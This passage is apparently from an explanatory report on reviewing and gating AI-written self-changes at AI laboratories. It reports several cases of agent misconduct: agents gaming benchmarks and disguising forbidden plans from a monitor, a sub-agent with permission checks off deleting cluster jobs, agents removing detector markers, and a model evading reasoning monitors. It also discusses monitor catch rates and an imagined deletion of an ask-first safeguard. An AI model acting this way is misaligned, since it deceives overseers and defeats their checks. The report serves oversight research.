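In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported winner.

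The true number of attempts is unknown because the monitor may have missed some. If it caught half of them, there were 78, or 4.9% of transcripts. If it caught one in five, there were 195, or 12%. A team could estimate the share it catches by planting known cheats among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says this may not be true of future models. The agents, the reviewer that checked the rules and the model that confirmed the cheating were all versions of Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots.

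### Losses that the gate lets through

The capability check uses 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests instruction following. A method fails only if its whole 95% confidence interval on any one of these sets lies below the untrained model's interval. If the untrained model succeeds on 70% of the IFEval prompts, its interval runs from about 64% to 76%. A trained model that succeeds on 60% has an interval from about 53% to 67%, so the two overlap and the method passes.

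At these sample sizes, a method can lose up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass the check. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The winning method against reward hacking also lost 10 points on mathematics. Written safeguards are instructions too, so a model that follows instructions less reliably may be less safe in ways the benchmarks don't cover.

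The team could tighten the check without running more tests by using a standard test of the difference between two scores. Requiring that two intervals no longer overlap takes more evidence to detect a loss. At the usual 5% level, the standard test would lower the limit to about 70% of the current one, or 8 to 9 points, and would probably have rejected those five winners. Looking at the methods together would also help, because chance is unlikely to explain score drops in all ten, even if no single drop is conclusive.

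Every method in this study started from an untrained model, so the losses didn't build up as they could in a loop that made each winning method the next baseline.

The check also covers only three abilities. In two larger runs, twelve agents worked for a week on ten safety problems at once, and the gate also rejected models that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.6, where 100 would be perfect. The highest-scoring method overall reached 48.0, but it failed the refusal check, as did every method that scored between the two. Without this check, the gate would have accepted the highest-scoring method even though it made the model refuse more harmless requests.

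Even the accepted winner only just passed. Its average refusal rating was 1.047, worse than the limit of 1.024, and it was accepted because its confidence interval just touched the limit. The winner in a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001. A long search is likely to produce such close calls. If refusing more raises the safety score, the best method that passes will often be right at the limit, and will sometimes have passed by luck.

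A check for losses on individual safety problems had the same weakness. It rejected a submission only if the loss was statistically significant. In the 32-billion-parameter run, 135 of 340 submissions did worse than the untrained model at withholding harmful help, but most of these losses were small, and the check rejected only two submissions in the whole run.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

The reported winner for each failure was chosen from about 150 scored methods, so its score is probably too high. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the winner would still appear about 8 points better than it was. The actual exaggeration is probably smaller because the methods differed in quality.

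For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winners were about as safe as the median methods. Either the top of the leaderboard mostly reflects luck and overfitting, or gains above the median are too small to detect with only four methods per failure. In both cases, a team would lose little safety by choosing a method slightly below the top that reduces general ability less. But accepting any gain, however small, is risky. The lowest-ranked deception method in the table had a positive benchmark score but made the model significantly more deceptive in the audit.

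This bias affects the size of the reported gains more than the conclusion that the methods work, because the Petri audit also supports that conclusion and was not used in the selection.

### Training a stronger successor

In the test closest to a real self-change, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

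Here, however, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent audit. The 65% is the best of more than 50 results on that measure, which biases the comparison with the released model in favour of the selected version. To repeat the final step of the earlier gate, the team would need a second audit that neither the agent nor the researchers had used to choose a version.

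Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap for a research loop, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that such training had side effects.

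## How AI laboratories make and review AI-written changes

Few changes at AI laboratories go through an approval process as elaborate as the one in Anthropic's August 2026 study. Most are everyday code edits, and AI systems now write the majority of them. Outsiders know how these edits are reviewed mainly from the laboratories' own accounts, of which Anthropic's are the most detailed.

### What the figures on AI-written work measure

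In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code, as Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*. By September, Claude's share of code contributions was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Part of the apparent rise could come from a difference in what was counted, because Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more in the spring when they included scripts and experimental code.

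In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models, and nobody outside the company has checked the ratings.

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (The Decoder). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. These figures can both be true because an engineer who describes a bug to an agent and lets it write the whole fix has steered the change without writing any of it.

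These percentages don't measure how closely people reviewed the changes. Two engineers may carefully read a change that an AI wrote, and an engineer may steer a change without ever reading the result.

### How the Claude Code team accepts a change

Claude Code, the program that lets Claude edit files and run commands, is a harness in the sense used here. Claude writes about 90% of it. When Claude changes a prompt or tool in Claude Code, it makes a self-change in a product with many users.

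*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the checks a change must pass. Before anyone else sees the change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews it without the first agent's context. The change then becomes a pull request, a formal proposal to alter the shared code. Several agents look for bugs in it, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security flaws. Any unresolved finding blocks the change.

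A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve each change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. New features go to Anthropic's employees first and to other users gradually, and the team can switch most of them off quickly.

This rule is looser than the one Anthropic described before. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the automated reviewer ran on nearly every pull request but could not approve any, because approval was "still a human call". The same post gives a reason for the change. Code output per Anthropic engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. Requiring human approval may add little if the reviewer has only skimmed the code.

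The team's main evidence that the new process works is that the share of merged pull requests it had to revert fell by more than 40% from June to September 2026, while the number merged more than doubled. That is encouraging, but if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by 20%. The share could also fall because agents split their work into smaller pull requests, or because the team switches off a faulty feature instead of reverting the code.

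A bigger problem is that people revert only the changes they notice. If Claude deleted the rule in its own harness that it ask before acting (change C), tasks would finish sooner and most users would see this as an improvement.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't rise. If a human reviewer and an automated one catch the same faults, removing the human leaves the revert rate unchanged but reduces the safety margin, which resembles the masked deletions in So and colleagues' experiments.

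It is unclear how much human review the automated reviewer can replace. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so the result is good evidence for adding the automated reviewer. To justify removing human reviewers, Anthropic would need to know how many of the faults they catch are missed by the automated reviewer, counting missing safeguards as faults. The rise in pull requests with substantive review comments, from 16% to 54%, doesn't show this either, because it doesn't separate correct comments from false alarms.

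Repeated review gives a harmful change more chances to be approved. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Most such rounds presumably fix real faults. But if an agent kept resubmitting a harmful change to a reviewer that blocked it 90% of the time, independently in each round, the chance of at least one approval in fifty rounds would be over 99%. Real rounds are not independent, which lowers this chance, but the agent also sees the reviewer's objections, which could help it get the change approved.

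### How many changes people can read

The volume of changes can grow quickly. Anthropic (2026) reports that its main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, received an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a chart, with Willison's own annotations, that shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

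To illustrate with invented staff numbers, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people who each review code for one hour a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Together they can review 4,000 changes a day.

| Changes per day | Hours needed to read all of them | Share people can read | Minutes per change if they read all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 625 | 100% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 40% | 6 |
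| 17,000 | 4,250 | 24% | 3.5 |
| 30,000 | 7,500 | 13% | 2 |
| 60,000 | 15,000 | 7% | 1 |

Reading faster is not a solution. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read more than about 500 lines an hour. At that pace, a reviewer can read 125 lines in 15 minutes and 17 in two minutes. Hiring more reviewers would not be enough either, since reading all 30,000 changes would take 7,500 people at an hour a day each.

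A laboratory at this scale has to choose which changes people read, and that choice becomes part of the gate. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 daily changes are harmful. If people read 4,000 at random, they will see about four of the 30. If a classifier picks the 4,000 and includes 24 of the harmful ones, six go unread. If people catch 90% of the harmful changes they read, they will miss another two or three. Most of the harmful changes that escape human review in this example are ones the classifier didn't select, so more careful reading wouldn't catch them, though the automated checks may still catch some.

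*RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a model scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident in production. Low-scoring changes can merge without human review if they pass the other checks. When Meta raised the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the share of changes it could automate rose to about 60%. Such a score is suited to catching changes that crash a service, but it would probably be low for a change that deletes one sentence from a prompt, so a team should always require human review for changes to its prompts, tests and monitoring code.

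### Training changes and new models

Most of this published detail is about product code. Laboratories have disclosed much less about who reviews AI-written changes to training code, training data and tests, where a mistake could end up in a model's weights. No laboratory appears to have published how often its review of such changes lets a harmful one through.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused training of unreleased models on its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise and receive rewards, for several weeks. It built a classifier to monitor these environments and adapted the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. This shows that Anthropic can hold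 back training tasks it is unsure about, but it doesn't measure how many bad ones the classifier finds.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists pull-request monitoring as a safeguard. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes pull-request reviews among the measures that can block an action, and describes a review process for new models before internal use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about. If one did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to limit catastrophic harm, compared with "likely" for misalignment it knows about. Value drift that no test has detected would count as unknown misalignment.

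The August report also describes a failure much like change C. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the logs nor the automated monitoring covered these agents, so people found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that can block such actions. The instructions had stayed in the harness after people stopped paying attention to them, and a gate that examines only new changes would not have rechecked them.

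### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has examined Anthropic's work more closely than any other outside group has publicly reported doing. Its staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the central estimate is right, a four-week safety test now spans as much progress as eight weeks did before.

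METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about speed, and it can't show whether Anthropic's gates work. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

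This omission matters because Anthropic had earlier named human code review as a new bottleneck. If review still slows the work, people are probably still reading a good share of the changes. If it no longer does, either the automated checks have become good enough to take over or people have stopped reading the changes. The public evidence doesn't show which of these is true.

METR also criticised how Anthropic had reported its speed-up from AI. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it was less certain and considered a factor above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic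 risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An estimate of 1.97 is too close to the limit of 2 to tell which side the true value is on. The winning methods in Anthropic's study also passed a refusal check by a tiny margin, but in this case the developer was measuring itself, and readers of the public version could not see how close the estimate was to the limit.

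In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Reviews of this kind depend on what the developer provides. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't find harmful changes that the developer's own checks missed.

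### How often the proposers cheat

A gate's results also depend on which AI agent proposes the changes. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. The rates differ by a factor of almost 80. The last column of the table shows the results for the hypothetical gate from the discussion of base rates, which blocks 90% of harmful changes and 5% of good ones, counting each cheating run as a harmful change.

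| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating among accepted changes (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.1% |

If a wrong acceptance is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, at most about 1% of accepted changes should be harmful. With the same gate, the first three models would stay within this limit and the other two would far exceed it. Choosing a different proposer could reduce wrong acceptances more than a considerable improvement to the gate would.

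These rates come from test scenarios, and everyday work may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. They don't cover changes C and D, in which the agent gets a better score without cheating while a safeguard or a value weakens.

The calculation also assumes that the gate catches every model's cheating equally well, which is doubtful. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its low cheating rate could therefore partly reflect better behaviour when it recognises a test. A catch rate measured on an older model may be too high for a new proposer, so a team that relies on such a monitor needs to measure the rate again for each one.

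## Proposals for reviewing and approving self-changes

A gate that works well against one proposer may work badly against another, so most proposals for governing research loops combine several controls. Gong and colleagues recommend limits on what a system may change, tests before acceptance, approval by someone other than the proposer, and records that make recovery possible. Other proposals sort changes by risk or slow the loop down. Each control would have stopped only some of the failures reported so far, and each blocks or delays some good changes.

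### Keeping tests and safety rules out of reach

The most direct control removes the proposer's write access to whatever judges it. Ganesan's protected core does this for the scorers and the gate. Gong and colleagues extend the idea to permissions, so a coding agent could propose new skills but not widen its own access. Under their rule, a change to an evaluator needs approval from an authority that the change cannot alter or replace.

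Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese review of self-improving systems, mentions an early example of the problem in EURISKO, a program from 1981 that learned to forge its contributions in a list of who had discovered what. Write protection would have stopped both this and the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers its detector relied on. It would not have stopped the agents in Anthropic's April 2026 project, which worked out hidden answers from the scores they received, without needing to edit a file.

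Hiding the tests reduced reward hacking in AIDE² but did not end it. This system, described in the same review, ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improved versions of an agent.

Protecting the safety text as well as the tests blocks change C, which deletes the ask-first rule. In So and colleagues' experiments, this added little burden but protected only the text someone had thought to freeze. A loop can't repair a fault in a protected file. If the answer key is wrong for 5 tasks in 100, the gate will penalise correct solutions to those five until a person corrects the key. Agents should therefore have a way to report faults in files they can't edit.

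### What a machine-checked gate proves

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, goes further and checks the gate itself by computer. Soni's system, Antahkarana, is open software for running agents that learn from experience. Before the developers add a capability, they write the tests it must pass, so neither they nor the system can adjust the target afterwards. For self-improvement, the gate follows five rules:

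| Rule | What the gate requires | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gain | A verified improvement that has also passed an adversarial test; ties and losses fail | The tests cover what matters, and the gain isn't luck |
| Fixed gate | The proposer cannot edit the acceptance criteria | The real permissions match those in the model |
| One-step rollback | A record of each change's ancestry and a way to undo it in one step | Someone notices the harm in time |
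| Fresh tests | No acceptance on the strength of old tests alone | The new tests are as demanding as the old ones |
| External score | Verified correct answers count, and the model's stated confidence does not | The answer key is right |

Soni modelled the gate as a small program with 72 possible inputs. A checker went through all of them and found that the gate followed the five rules every time. To test whether the checker could detect violations, Soni also built five broken gates, one for each rule, and the checker found a counterexample in each.

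In a test with real models, the gate let a small model raise its accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70% by adopting a strategy the model had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. When a model could already solve the tasks, the gate accepted no candidates.

These results verify the gate's logic, but not the evidence that people and other programs feed into it. Under its rules, the gate should accept a change when it receives the input "gain verified, adversarial test passed, tests fresh, rollback ready". But change C produces this input if the adversarial test never checks whether the agent asks before deleting, and so does change D, the retraining that weakens refusals, if nobody tests refusals. The checker covered every input the gate can receive, but not the many ways a real change can produce each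 one.

The two rejected candidates were also easy cases, because any gate that compares verified accuracy would reject both. Soni acknowledges that the accuracy figures come from one run and that all the results come from the project's own tests.

The reported overhead is 0.021 milliseconds per request, or 0.008% of the total response time. This covers safety checks and routing while the system is in use. Writing fresh tests and running an adversarial test for every candidate would take far longer.

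Another part of the system may automatically apply a change that makes the system's rules stricter if the change passes the tests, but a person must approve any change that makes them looser. The system determines whether a change is stricter or looser itself instead of relying on the proposer's description, and it closes any proposal whose measured effect differs from the predicted one.

This rule would send change C to a person no matter how much the score rose, which none of the gates based on gains would do. It works best when the rules being changed are numeric, since a lower alert threshold is clearly stricter. Rules written as sentences are harder to compare for strictness. When So and colleagues had a model look for weakened password rules, most of the rewrites it flagged were actually stricter.

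Automatic tightening can also produce too many notifications. In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of actions that trigger a notification would about double, from 20% to 41%. Further reductions could make the agent interrupt people constantly, without anyone having approved any of the changes.

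### Separate decisions on capability and safety

Several proposals would judge safety separately from capability, so that a large gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other. Gong and colleagues also separate testing from permission. A test produces evidence, and someone with authority then decides whether the system may use the change and how widely. One reason for the second step, given in Chen and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents, is that information that was harmless where it arose can become unsafe when an agent reuses it with more authority. For example, a note about one customer's preferences might become a rule for all customers.

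The experiments support using separate safety tests. In Shao and colleagues' work, a refusal test would have caught the harm done by the new workflow, and comparisons with the original model would have caught the slow decline under self-training. Sahoo and colleagues' rule checks found violations that their drift index barely registered. But in So and colleagues' experiments, separate tests missed the loss of overlapping safeguards because the agent behaved well until someone changed the model.

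These tests can also block large gains. In the larger of Anthropic's August runs, the check on refusals ruled out the method with the highest safety score, which was a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the model willing to answer harmless requests.

The evaluator should also be independent of the proposer. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), an essay from the Economic Observer, proposes dividing the stages of evaluation so that no single system can complete the loop alone. Anthropic's August gate does not meet that standard, because versions of the same model both proposed and checked the methods.

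Using different models as reviewers may not be enough, because they can share blind spots. Suppose two models each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful changes get past both. But if half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% get past both, so the second reviewer only halves the number of misses.

People from outside the company could also review changes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law requiring AI companies to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has begun working with such evaluators. They could address a weakness in METR's reviews, some of which relied on reports that Anthropic had written. They could also examine a random sample of accepted changes for harm that the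 company's own checks had missed. Sampling would delay few changes, but it would mostly find harmful ones after the gate had accepted them.

### Tests that go stale

One objection to fixed tests is that they lose value over time, as the proposer adapts to them and new kinds of failure appear that they don't cover. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns to modify its test harness instead of bypassing a permission check, so it would still pass the old tests for permission bypass.

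Replacing the tests creates a different problem, because scores from different tests aren't comparable. Suppose an agent asks before deleting in 95% of cases on the old test and 80% on a new one. The agent may have become worse, or the new test may just be harder. Running the original agent on the new test shows which explanation is right. If the original also scores 80%, the new test is harder. If it scores 94%, the agent has become worse in a way that the old test couldn't detect.

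Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of rescoring for evaluators as well as tests. When a loop replaces a reviewing model, the team can have the old and new reviewers score the same saved versions, so any difference in scores must come from the reviewers. A team should therefore keep the old tests, add new ones regularly, and save enough versions of the system to run both. Soni's freshness rule covers only adding new tests.

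### Sorting changes by risk

If every change gets the same review, most of the reviewers' time goes to harmless ones. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours of human review a day for 10,000 changes, of which 200 are sensitive because they affect prompts, tests, monitoring or training. An equal split gives each change six minutes. If reviewers instead spend two hours on each sensitive change, twenty times as long, the other 9,800 still get nearly four minutes each.

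There are different views on what to sort by. Gong and colleagues would scale safeguards with how much of the system a change affects, how long it lasts and how far it could spread. The Economic Observer essay sorts systems by how much of the research they do themselves:

| Level | What the AI system does | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
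| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes structures | Limits on resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; top security and joint international evaluation |

Karpathy's loop belongs in level 2, and the Darwin Gödel Machine probably in level 3. An outside test of whether agents really run their tools could have exposed the disabled detector. But levels based only on the system don't distinguish a better file-editing tool (change A) from the deletion of a safeguard, since the same agent might propose both. Gong and colleagues' approach is more useful for decisions about individual changes.

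It is safer to sort changes by the part of the system they modify than by their apparent content, and to treat shared memory and workflows as sensitive even when an edit looks harmless. A classifier looking for dangerous text would probably have put SE-Agent's saved notes in the lowest tier, although they made the agent far less likely to refuse malicious requests.

Small edits that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found 43 such pairs. If both edits in a pair go to the lowest tier, nobody may look at the combination, so a team should also test the whole system after a set number of minor changes.

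Sorting individual changes does not settle when the whole research programme needs stricter oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds for stricter oversight and to set out how monitoring should escalate. Its launch statement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026), lists three possible responses: closer monitoring, coordinated action and a pause in development. When the project began in August 2026 with a grant of $875,000, there were no agreed signals for when to use any of them. Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

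The institute expects self-improvement to arrive through many small gains in models, tools and the software that connects them, rather than in one breakthrough. A threshold based only on a model's test scores could therefore miss it. A threshold based on the speed of research would cover more, but speed is hard to measure, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's estimate showed. A useful threshold would also need rules for who does the measuring and what happens when the result is unclear.

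### Lineage and recovery

Gong and colleagues say every accepted change should have a record of where it came from, what evidence supported it, who or what approved it, and what later depended on it. Such a record let researchers find the edit that disabled the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector. It would also have helped Anthropic investigate why its sub-agents deleted many jobs.

Keeping rejected proposals also lets a team check whether its gate favours harmful changes. Gong and colleagues compare the average risk of the changes a gate accepts with the average risk of all the changes proposed. In their example, two equally likely proposals lead to harmful actions in 10% and 30% of cases, an average of 20%. A gate that always picks the second raises the average risk by 10 percentage points. A team that saw only the accepted changes could not tell whether the gate was favouring harmful proposals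 or the proposer was offering nothing better.

Rollback is simple just after a bad change and harder later. Suppose a team has accepted 60 changes and finds that the tenth was harmful. Going back to version 9 also discards the 50 later changes. If the team can tell from its records that only 15 of those depended on the tenth, it can isolate and retest the 15 and keep the other 35. This fails if the records are incomplete. It also fails if the team has trained a model on data from the whole period, because almost everything after the training then depends on the bad change.

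It is also hard to show that a repair has worked. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attempt proves an attack is possible, whereas recovery has to cover every place where the harmful information could become active again. Their review drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing later versions, or on what happens when a repaired system starts learning again. Gong and colleagues suggest an experiment that would provide some of this evidence. The experimenter introduces a known fault, lets the system learn from it, removes the source and measures the harm that remains. The experimenter then repairs the system, resumes learning and checks whether the fault comes back.

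Keeping records delays few changes, so it is worth doing for all of them, but it stops no harmful change by itself.

### Waiting before a new model joins the research

A waiting period slows the loop by delaying when a new model can start improving its successors. Amodei's proposed law would bar a significantly more capable model from this work for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

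Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assessed these plans for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are the median delays in the group's model, if developers kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
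| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values it as practice, but recommends a longer one. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's separate six-week delay in pretraining its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

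The main disagreement is over how much time is needed to make AI development safe. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary and favours pausing AI research while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach far more dangerous systems; six such waits would total 84 days.

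A waiting period can help reviewers decide whether to approve a self-change, even if it hardly delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Two weeks is enough to compare the new model's refusals with the original's and to measure again how often the monitors catch cheating. It may be too short to reveal faults that appear only after long use, as happened with the simulated customer-service agent that suddenly became unsafe after about 60 rounds. The wait would be a stronger safeguard if it ended only when the model had passed specified tests.

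The wait doesn't cover changes C and A, because both are harness edits that an older model can make. At early September's rate, about 238,000 changes would merge into Anthropic's main repository during a 14-day wait.

### Human approval at volume

Human approval is the most common last safeguard. The Economic Observer essay would require it for every major change before deployment. One objection is that approval becomes a formality when thousands of changes need it, and Anthropic's own account of skimmed pull requests supports this.

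Human reviewers may also be too slow. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), a post by a technology analyst, recounts an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before the researchers had read the complaints.

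In that experiment people could receive warnings, but the work continued while the warnings went unread. Approval works only if the loop waits for it and treats silence as a refusal. Waiting for approval of every change would be impractical, but it is feasible for a few kinds, such as edits to tests, looser safety rules and new model weights. With fewer decisions to make, reviewers would also have time to ask for more tests.

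A team can test whether approval has become a formality by planting known harmful changes among the real ones, in a copy of the system where they can do no damage. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted changes could still miss up to 14% of such changes, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59. The planted changes should include deleted safeguards as well as obvious cheating, since reviewers may be much better at spotting the cheating.

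### Strict gates and less careful rivals

Each of these controls takes time, so a strict laboratory might lose its lead to one that accepts more risk. The Huxiu essay observed in July 2026 that no major AI company had slowed its own models because of warnings about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has since announced a delay, though a short one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

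*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that there are not yet clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. An example shows why a rival's choice matters when a laboratory sets its gate. Suppose the leading laboratory has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if its gate is strict and a 10% chance if its gate is lax. Two laboratories with the same kind of gate are equally likely to lead, but a laboratory with a lax gate has a 70% chance of leading one with a strict gate.

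| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster with a strict gate | 2% | 7.6% |
| Risk of disaster with a lax gate | 7.6% | 10% |
| Strictness pays if a disaster is this many times as bad as losing the lead | More than 3.6 | More than 8.3 |

Loosening the gate always raises a laboratory's chance of leading by 20 percentage points. It adds less risk when the rival is already lax, because the rival may well cause a disaster anyway. If both laboratories consider a disaster five times as bad as losing the lead, each will stay strict only if it expects the other to, so an agreement that both can verify would be valuable. If they consider a disaster ten times as bad, each does better by staying strict whatever the other does.

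Another problem with the objection is that strict gates do not always slow a laboratory down. The error budgets did, because they blocked most small gains. But the AppWorld loops that accepted any higher score ended up no better at new tasks than the agent they started with, so a stricter gate there would have blocked almost no real improvement. Amodei adds that careful practices can spread through competition, because companies copy whatever helps a rival attract staff and customers. That seems more likely for visible commitments, such as hosting outside evaluators, than for the strictness of an internal gate.

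### Suggested review for each type of change

The table shows which of these controls to combine for each type of change. Lineage records should cover every type. The assignments are judgements, because the experiments tested the controls separately and not as a complete system.

| Type of change | Suggested review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fix | Automatic tests, including tasks where the agent must use the tool safely; no routine human approval | Two similar editing tools scored 40.5% and 23.3% in the Darwin Gödel Machine; 65.5% of security-related tool tasks ended unsafely in Shao and colleagues' tests |
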